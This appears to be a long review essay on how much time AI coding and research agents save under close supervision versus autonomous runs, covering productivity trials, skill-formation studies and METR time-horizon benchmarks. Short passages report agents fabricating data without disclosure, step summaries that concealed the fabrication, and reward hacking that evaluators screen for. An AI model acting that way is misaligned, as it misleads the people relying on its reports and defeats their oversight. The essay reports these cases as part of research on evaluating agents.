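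In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the bias using the experiment's own data. AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, which suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps even if they misjudge how much. The developer who gained most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the sample, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a best guess, and it can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as the 20-hour job.

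Pay may have played a part too. METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI. METR believes higher expectations of AI mattered more, but the two changes happened together, so the data can't separate their effects.

METR considers self-reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. When a developer has three agents working on three tasks, the hours overlap, and there is no single correct way to divide them among the tasks. The trial's time measure is therefore least reliable for the developers who delegate most.

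### A shrinking control group

Researchers had trouble keeping people away from AI before METR's rerun. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for access. In pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial at Anthropic, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and 25% did so even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruiting platform and checked screen recordings. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used a limited chatbot in place of a control group without AI, partly because people so often break a ban on AI.

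METR has listed several ways to address the problem, most of which have drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to accept the no-AI condition, but they leave less time for long tasks. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would deter even more of those who refuse to work without AI, and it makes effects harder to detect. Giving everyone the same task prevents them from choosing their tasks, but it is less realistic than having them work on their own projects. METR's fixed-task pilot used this design, and nobody in it had to work without AI.

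### What people learn when they delegate

In Shen and Tamkin's main trial, 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The AI group scored 17% lower, which Anthropic equates to nearly two letter grades. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug. AI did not make people significantly faster. In a pilot with 20 people, it had, because those without it got stuck on Python issues unrelated to Trio. The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers added hints about those issues. Some participants also spent up to 11 minutes in total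 writing to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
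| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who had the AI write all their code finished first but understood little. Those who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer and scored 26 points higher. The two people with the best scores also had the AI write their code, but then asked questions until they understood the code. This suggests that delegating work to AI harms understanding less if the person studies the result afterward.

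As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the trial randomly assigned access to AI but not how people used it, so these differences might come from the participants rather than their patterns of use. Someone who already found the material confusing may have been quicker to hand the work to the AI. With groups of two to seven, a couple of unusual participants could also shift an average. The same paper describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. There too, those who asked for explanations gained, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions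 instead of hints.

Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less typing and thought from the user than a chat assistant does. Balepur and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Students who used an agent did better on the task than those who used a chatbot, but understood their code less well.

For research, the loss matters most at review. In the earlier three-hour example, delegation with corrections took 104 minutes when the reviewer caught nine failures in ten. If a reviewer who understood the work less well caught only eight in ten, the expected time would rise to 154 minutes, only 26 minutes less than doing the task by hand. Nobody has yet measured how many more errors people miss when their quiz scores drop. The participants were also learning something new, and an expert who delegates familiar work may lose much less.

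### How much autonomy the trials contained

In the code-completion trials, developers accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial only answered when someone wrote to it. In METR's first trial, Cursor included an agent that could search and edit files, run commands and fix its own errors. Developers used the agent features on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI. The claim in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) that every study in this literature concerns completion or chat tools is therefore slightly too strong. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that METR's developers used a limited agent interactively and not autonomously. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds for it, while others waited a couple of minutes on larger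 changes.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about close supervision of weak agents. Becker and colleagues also had preliminary results for agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked alone on tasks from several of the same projects. The agents often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A developer would have had to finish these changes, and the trial did not measure how long that would take. Nor did it test more expensive approaches, such as running many agents in parallel and having another model pick the best result.

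METR came closest to a randomized trial of modern agents in its late-2025 rerun, but it randomized only whether developers could use AI and let them decide how. No trial from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to use agents or work without AI on tasks of a day or more. Even such a trial could not distinguish what people gain by steering an agent every few minutes from what they gain by letting it work overnight.

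## Experiments that compare the two modes directly

A few studies vary how closely a person steers the AI, rather than whether the person has AI. Most are small, and the best-known ones tested models from 2024 and 2025, which are far less capable than today's agents. Nearly all of them measure the quality of the result, but few measure the human time each mode takes, even though extra human time would be much of the burden of limiting long runs.

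### A coding assistant and a coding agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students program with two tools. GitHub Copilot suggested code and answered questions in a chat, using a model the student chose. OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could edit files, run commands and browse the web on its own. All the students used Copilot every week, and none had used a coding agent before. Each student worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task: analyzing data from the web, adding a feature to existing code, or fixing a bug.

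With the agent, 60% of the students solved their task, against 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent, not counting time spent watching it work, and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Including the agent's running time, the agent sessions took 27.9 minutes, so the agent roughly halved the students' own working time but didn't get the task done sooner. The students had nothing else to do while it ran, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there".

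The time comparison is weak evidence because it covers only about five successes with Copilot and 12 with the agent. Three of the four researchers also worked at All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands. Most importantly, a person supervised the AI in both conditions, so the study measures what people gain by checking in less often. A limit that let agents work for a few minutes at a time would preserve most of that gain.

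Chen and colleagues also provide an indirect comparison with an agent working alone. They chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve, so unaided agents had a success rate near zero, while students working with an agent reached 60%. Some of that difference may come from luck, since an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try. The students usually pasted in the task description unchanged, so anything they added came later, when they told the agent what still didn't work.

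Of the students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and on the whole the students preferred to keep using Copilot. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that in Balepur and colleagues' comparison of an agent with a chatbot, the agent's advantage largely disappeared when students had to extend their program without the agent.

### Agents with and without a partner

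*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that work with a person to agents that work alone. Its 99 participants planned trips, analyzed tables of data or wrote related-work sections, which review earlier research, for scientific papers. Each person shared a workspace with a GPT-4o agent and could message it or edit the work directly. An autonomous agent got only the person's original request. The participants then compared the two results, making 50 comparisons for each type of task.

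Users preferred the joint result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. The 95% intervals are wide, but all stay above 50%. But the users had helped make the joint result, which probably biased them toward it. They also knew things their requests left out, such as which cities they wanted to see. A longer request might have closed part of the gap without supervision, but the study did not test this.

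Shao and colleagues also ran hundreds of tasks with another AI model playing the user. The simulated user had hidden information about its preferences, and each pair had 30 steps to finish. Pairs finished less often than agents working alone, mostly because the agent ignored messages or repeated itself, but their finished work was usually better. The two effects nearly cancel if unfinished tasks score zero. By that measure, the GPT-4o agent scored 0.49 with a partner and 0.52 alone on travel plans, 0.39 and 0.40 on data analysis, and 0.64 and 0.56 on related work. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with a partner on two of the three tasks.

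Real users kept going until every task was done, so simulated users may understate what supervision achieves. They may also understate how long supervision takes, because nobody counted the real users' time.

A smaller test compared two ways of supervising an agent. Professional travel planners and data analysts used one version in which they had to take turns with the agent, and another in which the agent kept working and they could step in at any moment. In both tasks, 70% preferred the version without turns. Requiring an agent to stop and wait after every step may therefore reduce the value of supervision.

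### Research pipelines with and without checkpoints

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) is an AI pipeline that takes a person's research idea, reviews the literature, plans and runs machine-learning experiments, and writes a report. In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, the person also reviews each stage when it ends, and either lets the pipeline continue or has it repeat the stage with notes on what to change.

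PhD students scored 15 papers from the autonomous mode at 3.8 out of 10 on average, using the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Outside researchers gave the co-pilot papers an average of 4.38. Accepted papers at the conference averaged about 5.9, well above both. Scores for soundness were higher with supervision, but scores for significance and contribution were nearly the same.

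The sample was small. The averages for each type of topic are multiples of a quarter point, which suggests that about four researchers took part, with two papers each. The researchers chose the topics for half of the co-pilot papers, while the autonomous papers all used a fixed list. All the co-pilot papers used o1-mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, but their scores were compared with the average for autonomous papers from three models. Against o1-mini's autonomous papers alone, the gain in the quality score falls from 0.75 to 0.45 on a four-point scale, though the gain in the overall score stays at 0.58. The researchers steering the pipeline rated its experiments and usefulness lower than the reviewers of the autonomous papers did, because they found it hard to get the agents to do exactly what they had in mind.

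*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with a 2026 model. Its pipeline ran on GPT-5.3-codex and went from idea to finished paper on ten machine-learning topics, at seven levels of human involvement. An AI judge scored the papers, and a paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The table counts a topic without a valid paper as not accepted.

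| Where the person steps in | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three early stages | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three late stages | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six chosen decision points | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every boundary between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
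| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Any human involvement produced better papers than none, but more involvement did not steadily improve them. Six interventions at well-chosen points, such as forming the hypothesis and reviewing the experiment's design, did much better than 23 spread over every stage. Liu and colleagues think routine approvals add noise without adding information. That may be right, but it is odd that the advantage mostly vanished, since a person who steps in at every stage also steps in at the six points that matter. Chance may explain part of this, as there were ten topics and apparently one run of each. The paper's text also gives the numbers of interventions as 19 and 29, while its table gives 6 and 23.

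In the same study, Liu and colleagues also ran the fully autonomous pipeline three times per topic and kept the highest-scoring paper. The pipeline produced a paper for every topic, and the mean score rose to 5.62, higher than with human approval at every stage. Selecting by score inflates the mean, and only three of the ten papers were accepted. Still, more computing power can achieve some of what light supervision does.

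A narrower test on 25 topics covered only the experiments. The six-point mode scored 0.648 and full autonomy scored 0.596, so human input made much less difference to running experiments than to producing a whole paper.

*PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared one autonomous paper from its pipeline with one that a person had helped to refine. An AI judge gave them 6.5 and 7.0 respectively in the paper's table, but the text reports a tie at 7.0. The two papers were on different topics, so the comparison shows little. A third run stalled before producing any results and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that a person mainly rescues weak runs and adds little to strong ones. This result and Liu and colleagues' both depend on AI judges, which can be far too generous. In Schmidgall and colleagues' study, AI reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1, while human reviewers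 gave them 3.8.

### Agents, workers and mixed teams

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, looked at speed and cost as well as quality. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded their screens. Four agent set-ups, running on GPT and Claude models of the time, did the same tasks alone.

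On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The researchers could estimate the cost of two set-ups, which came to $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a freelancer. But the agents' success rates were between 32.5% and 49.5% lower, and some failures were hard to see. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and didn't mention it. The cost figures leave out the time a person would need to find such errors.

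The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter used AI. Those who gave it single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower because they spent so long checking and debugging the output. The groups are too small for this to be strong evidence for supervised use, since only about nine of the 48 freelancers used AI for single steps and about three for whole tasks. Wang and colleagues add that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over whole tasks, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap.

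Their evidence on planned mixed teams is even more limited. It comes from one demonstration on one data-analysis task, chosen because the agent had failed it. The agent had been unable to find its way through the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the task took 68.7% less time than it took the person alone.

### When combinations do worse than the better partner

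The studies so far mostly favor some human involvement, but a much larger body of experiments seems to point the other way. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

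The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

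This fits the studies of agents better than it first appears to, because the agents that Shao and colleagues and Schmidgall and colleagues tested were weaker than a competent person or lacked information that the person had. Combinations tend to do better in those conditions. The type of task matters too. About 85% of the results in the meta-analysis came from decisions among fixed options, usually with the AI making a suggestion and the person choosing. These lost 0.27 on average. Tasks that involved creating something, as most research does, gained 0.19, but that gain could be due to chance because there were only 34 such results. Only three of the experiments divided the work into parts in advance, as a researcher does when giving an agent the code and keeping the interpretation.

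The studies also use different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of working with AI, while Wang and colleagues timed their mixed team against a person alone. Both results could hold even if the AI does best alone. The meta-analysis also does not measure human time, and a person might reasonably accept a slightly worse result from an autonomous run that took ten minutes of attention instead of three hours.

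Newer studies have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze studies of generative AI. Across 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the minority of results that also measured the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, though the researchers warn that the division may not be the cause. Humans checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

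### Two reasons why supervision might help

A supervisor can improve an agent's work by adding knowledge of what is wanted, such as which question matters or which method the field will accept, or by catching errors in execution, such as a bug or an invented number. The studies above do not separate these two contributions, even though the two have different implications as models improve.

Let u be the chance that the agent's version of the task matches what the person wants, and q the chance that it then carries the task out correctly. An agent working alone succeeds with probability u × q. A supervisor who adds knowledge raises u to u′, and one who catches a share k of the errors raises q to q + k(1 − q). The table uses illustrative values of 0.7 for u, 0.95 for u′ and one half for k.

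| What the supervisor does | Success if q = 0.5 | Success if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent works alone | 35% | 67% |
| Only adds knowledge of what is wanted | 48% | 90% |
| Only catches errors | 53% | 68% |
| Both | 71% | 93% |

Catching errors is worth 17.5 percentage points when the agent is unreliable, but less than two when it is reliable. Adding knowledge is worth 12.5 points with an unreliable agent and nearly 24 with a reliable one, because an agent that carries out instructions well gains more from having the right ones.

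Supervisors can also do harm. If the person spoils a share b of the correct results, by overruling the agent wrongly, then supervising execution helps only as long as

b < k(1 − q)/q.

At q = 0.5, the supervisor can spoil up to half of the correct results before doing net harm, but at q = 0.95 the limit falls to 2.6%. This would produce the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which people improved the results of a weaker AI and worsened those of a stronger one.

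Three things complicate the forecast. First, people may respond to better models by handing over longer tasks, which lowers q because longer tasks contain more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its own mistakes. Second, u may improve along with q, since better models may also be better at guessing what people mean or asking when a request is unclear. Third, a person who knows at the start what they want can put it in the instructions and let the agent run for hours without supervision. Steering matters when people find out what they want only by seeing early results, as researchers often do.

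### Which explanation the evidence favors

Shao and colleagues' results mostly reflect the users' knowledge of what they wanted. The simulated users had information that the agent could get only by asking. Among real users, the win rate was highest for travel plans, where personal taste matters most.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that supervision helps by catching errors. The coding tasks had fixed tests of success, and the students added little to the instructions but a good deal during debugging. Schmidgall and colleagues' results suggest the same, since supervision made the papers sounder but not more significant. In one of Liu and colleagues' topics, the autonomous pipeline compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data and reported identical results for all eight. An automatic check passed the paper because the numbers were real outputs of the code.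 With human guidance, the pipeline had to check that the methods gave different results, and the new paper reported real differences. Another AI could have made that check, so this kind of supervision may be the easiest to automate.

To catch errors, a supervisor has to be right where the agent is wrong. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found such cases in a test of answering questions from collections of documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, had about the same accuracy with the same search tool, but only one of them was right on 107 questions, which split 54 to 53. A pair could therefore do better than either alone, provided they could tell whose answer was right. The supervisor also has to be able to see the errors. Wang and colleagues found that agents' accounts of their steps often just restated the instruction, even where the agent had made up the data,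 so someone who read only those accounts would have missed the fabrication.

The cleanest test would supply each kind of help separately. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of one physicist supervising an agent that wrote cosmology software, proposes giving some stuck agents a generic prompt to reconsider their approach, others a physics concept, and others a pointer to the relevant code. If the generic prompt worked as well as the concept, the physicist's knowledge would not explain why the advice helped. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The physicist in the case study never gave wrong advice but stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the case can't be used to estimate how often advice would have hurt an agent that was doing well.

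### How far the older results carry over

No study appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues', Shao and colleagues' or Wang and colleagues' comparisons with real people and 2026 models. Their numbers for agents working alone are out of date. Chen and colleagues picked tasks that agents could not solve in early 2025, but by October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. Where supervision helped by catching errors, its advantage has probably shrunk for tasks of the same length. The finding that people know things their requests leave out should last longer, because it depends on the people as much as on the model.

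Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, put an agent and a person in a maze with a shared goal and varied which of them had the shorter route. The stronger models moved by themselves almost every time the person had no advantage, and handed the first move to the person about 80% of the time when the person's route was shorter. Fewer requests for help can therefore reflect good judgment. But a maze has a known shortest path, and researchers rarely know in advance whether they or the AI are closer to the answer.

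In domain-specific data science, *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) found that people working with AI still did better than either alone. The people chose the direction and corrected errors while the AI did the routine work. *HAS-Bench* (2026) increased human participation step by step in coding and research tasks. Average results improved, with signs of diminishing returns at the higher levels, but the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

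The newest models are also worse at working with others than alone. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks they shared with AI partners. Most models passed the ordinary version of most tasks, but every model's score fell by 20 to 47 points when a partner caused a problem. If the same holds with human partners, a careless supervisor could do more harm than a careful one would prevent by catching errors.

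## Benchmarks: how agents working alone fare as tasks get longer

Experiments with people take months, while researchers can benchmark a new model in a week or two, so benchmarks give a more recent picture of what agents can do alone. In most benchmarks, agents work without human help on every attempt, so the results show how often they succeed and how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer.

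### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known figures are METR's time horizons, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the average. Without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own test runs.

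Each agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

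Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of 0.6. On that curve, it would succeed on 91% of 15-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

### The trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and found that the horizon had grown faster, doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

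| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
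| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from METR's test of an early version of the model, reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

Time horizons have grown faster than people close to the work predicted. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

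In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

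### Why the older tasks stopped working for the best models

METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the 228-task set unreliable. To find the length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few such tasks remain. Only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

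METR (2026) found that about 80% of the task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

The curve can also mislead. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The results were now better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

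The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The figures therefore support the claim that horizons grew from minutes to many hours in three years, but not the claim that Mythos Preview's horizon is longer than Opus 4.6's.

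Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If anything, this makes the growth since 2025 more impressive than earlier growth.

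### Half the time or four times in five

The reliability a person needs depends on what happens after a failure. In the earlier example of a three-hour task, handing it over broke even at a 19% success rate because the person reviewed the result and could redo the work. A 50% horizon is a reasonable guide for that kind of delegation, but a poor one for a long run in which each step builds on the last and nobody checks the work until the end. In a run of five such steps, all five succeed only 3% of the time if each has a 50% chance of success, and 33% of the time if each has an 80% chance.

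Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a tenth of its 50% horizon, but the true gap may be smaller. Other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both of these maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be roughly eight hours and its 80% horizon roughly two hours 20 minutes.

According to METR (2026), some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check need a success rate of 98% or higher, far above 80%. Current data are not enough to estimate a 99% horizon. That would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, because if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

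An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the mixed third. A person who has learned which tasks the agent does reliably can leave it alone on those and supervise it on the others, or do them by hand.

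These figures also give a rough idea of what a limit on run length would have ruled out. METR says that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. If Opus 4.6 worked five times as fast, a one-hour cap would have allowed tasks that take people up to five hours, including everything the model did with 80% reliability. The cap would have ruled out longer tasks, on which the model failed at least 37% of the time, including those it would have completed successfully. Such a cap blocks more successful runs as horizons lengthen and fewer as agents get faster.

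### Agents against experts on the same clock

In 2024, people clearly outperformed agents on long tasks. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave agents and human experts seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a model train better within fixed computing power. More than 50 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total budget of two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts made better use of additional time, and with a total budget of 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

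That result is now out of date. METR's 228 tasks include five from RE-Bench, scored as pass or fail. Opus 4.5 always passed one but passed the other four at most half the time. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the last one 86% of the time. The five tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. METR regards the high scores as legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization problems in general.

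Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

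These speedups amount to 1.6 doublings for Opus 4, 5.7 for Mythos Preview and 2 for the researcher. The comparison is not exactly equivalent, because it doesn't show what a person would reach in a week. The task also suits an agent working alone unusually well. The agent can time the code after every change and find out within minutes whether it helped, so it doesn't need a person to point out its mistakes.

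Better models save people less time on such problems than the jump from three to 52 might suggest. In METR's fixed-task pilot, which also involved speeding up training code, people with Fable 5 worked only 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. The figures don't conflict, because the pilot compared two models released much closer together. They also measure different things, the speed of the code in Anthropic's test and people's working time in METR's.

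### Passing the tests and being usable

Fixed correctness checks work well for training code, where the goal is faster code with the same output. Other software also has to satisfy the people who will maintain it. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

The evidence comes from two METR studies. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone on 18 tasks from METR's first developer trial. Its changes passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, but none was ready to merge into the project's main code. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take by hand.

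At that rate, even an agent that passed every test would leave the person a third of the original work, so the speedup couldn't exceed threefold. Time spent on instructions and review would lower it further.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used SWE-bench, a standard test in which a model gets a real codebase and a bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. METR asked maintainers of some of the projects to review passing fixes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for their also rejecting some fixes written by people.

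The agents had one attempt and could not respond to reviewers, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. Some of the rejected fixes probably needed only one comment to be accepted, and a single round of review might be enough for many of them. The study therefore shows how far one-shot success overstates finished work, but not how many of the failures would need close supervision. Both studies also tested models that are at least a year old, and newer ones probably write code that maintainers like better.

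### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including game development, architecture, data analysis and video animation. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Reviewers rather than automatic tests judge the result, and the project counts as a success if they find it at least as good as the freelancer's. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours.

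In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

The delegation formula gives a rough estimate of how much time the change saves. Suppose that instructions and review take two hours on a project of 11.5 hours, and that the person redoes every failure. Delegating the project then saves time only if the success rate is above 17%. At 2.5%, the person loses an average of an hour and 40 minutes, while at 41.3%, reached just over a year later, the person saves an average of two hours and 45 minutes. The saving would be larger if the person could repair a failed result instead of starting over, but the index scores a nearly finished project the same as a useless one.

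Few of the projects resemble research, and a freelance brief has to make sense to a stranger. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. This is compatible with the freelance result, since a model can match a freelancer on four projects in ten and still fall short of what an employer expects from its staff.

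### Unclear goals, shared context and human help

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success. This makes them fair to agents and to the people METR times, but it removes much of what makes research hard to delegate. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often need less time, so a 12-hour horizon corresponds to fewer than 12 hours of an experienced researcher's work.

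Lack of context probably explains part of the gap between benchmarks and daily use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own researchers' requests.

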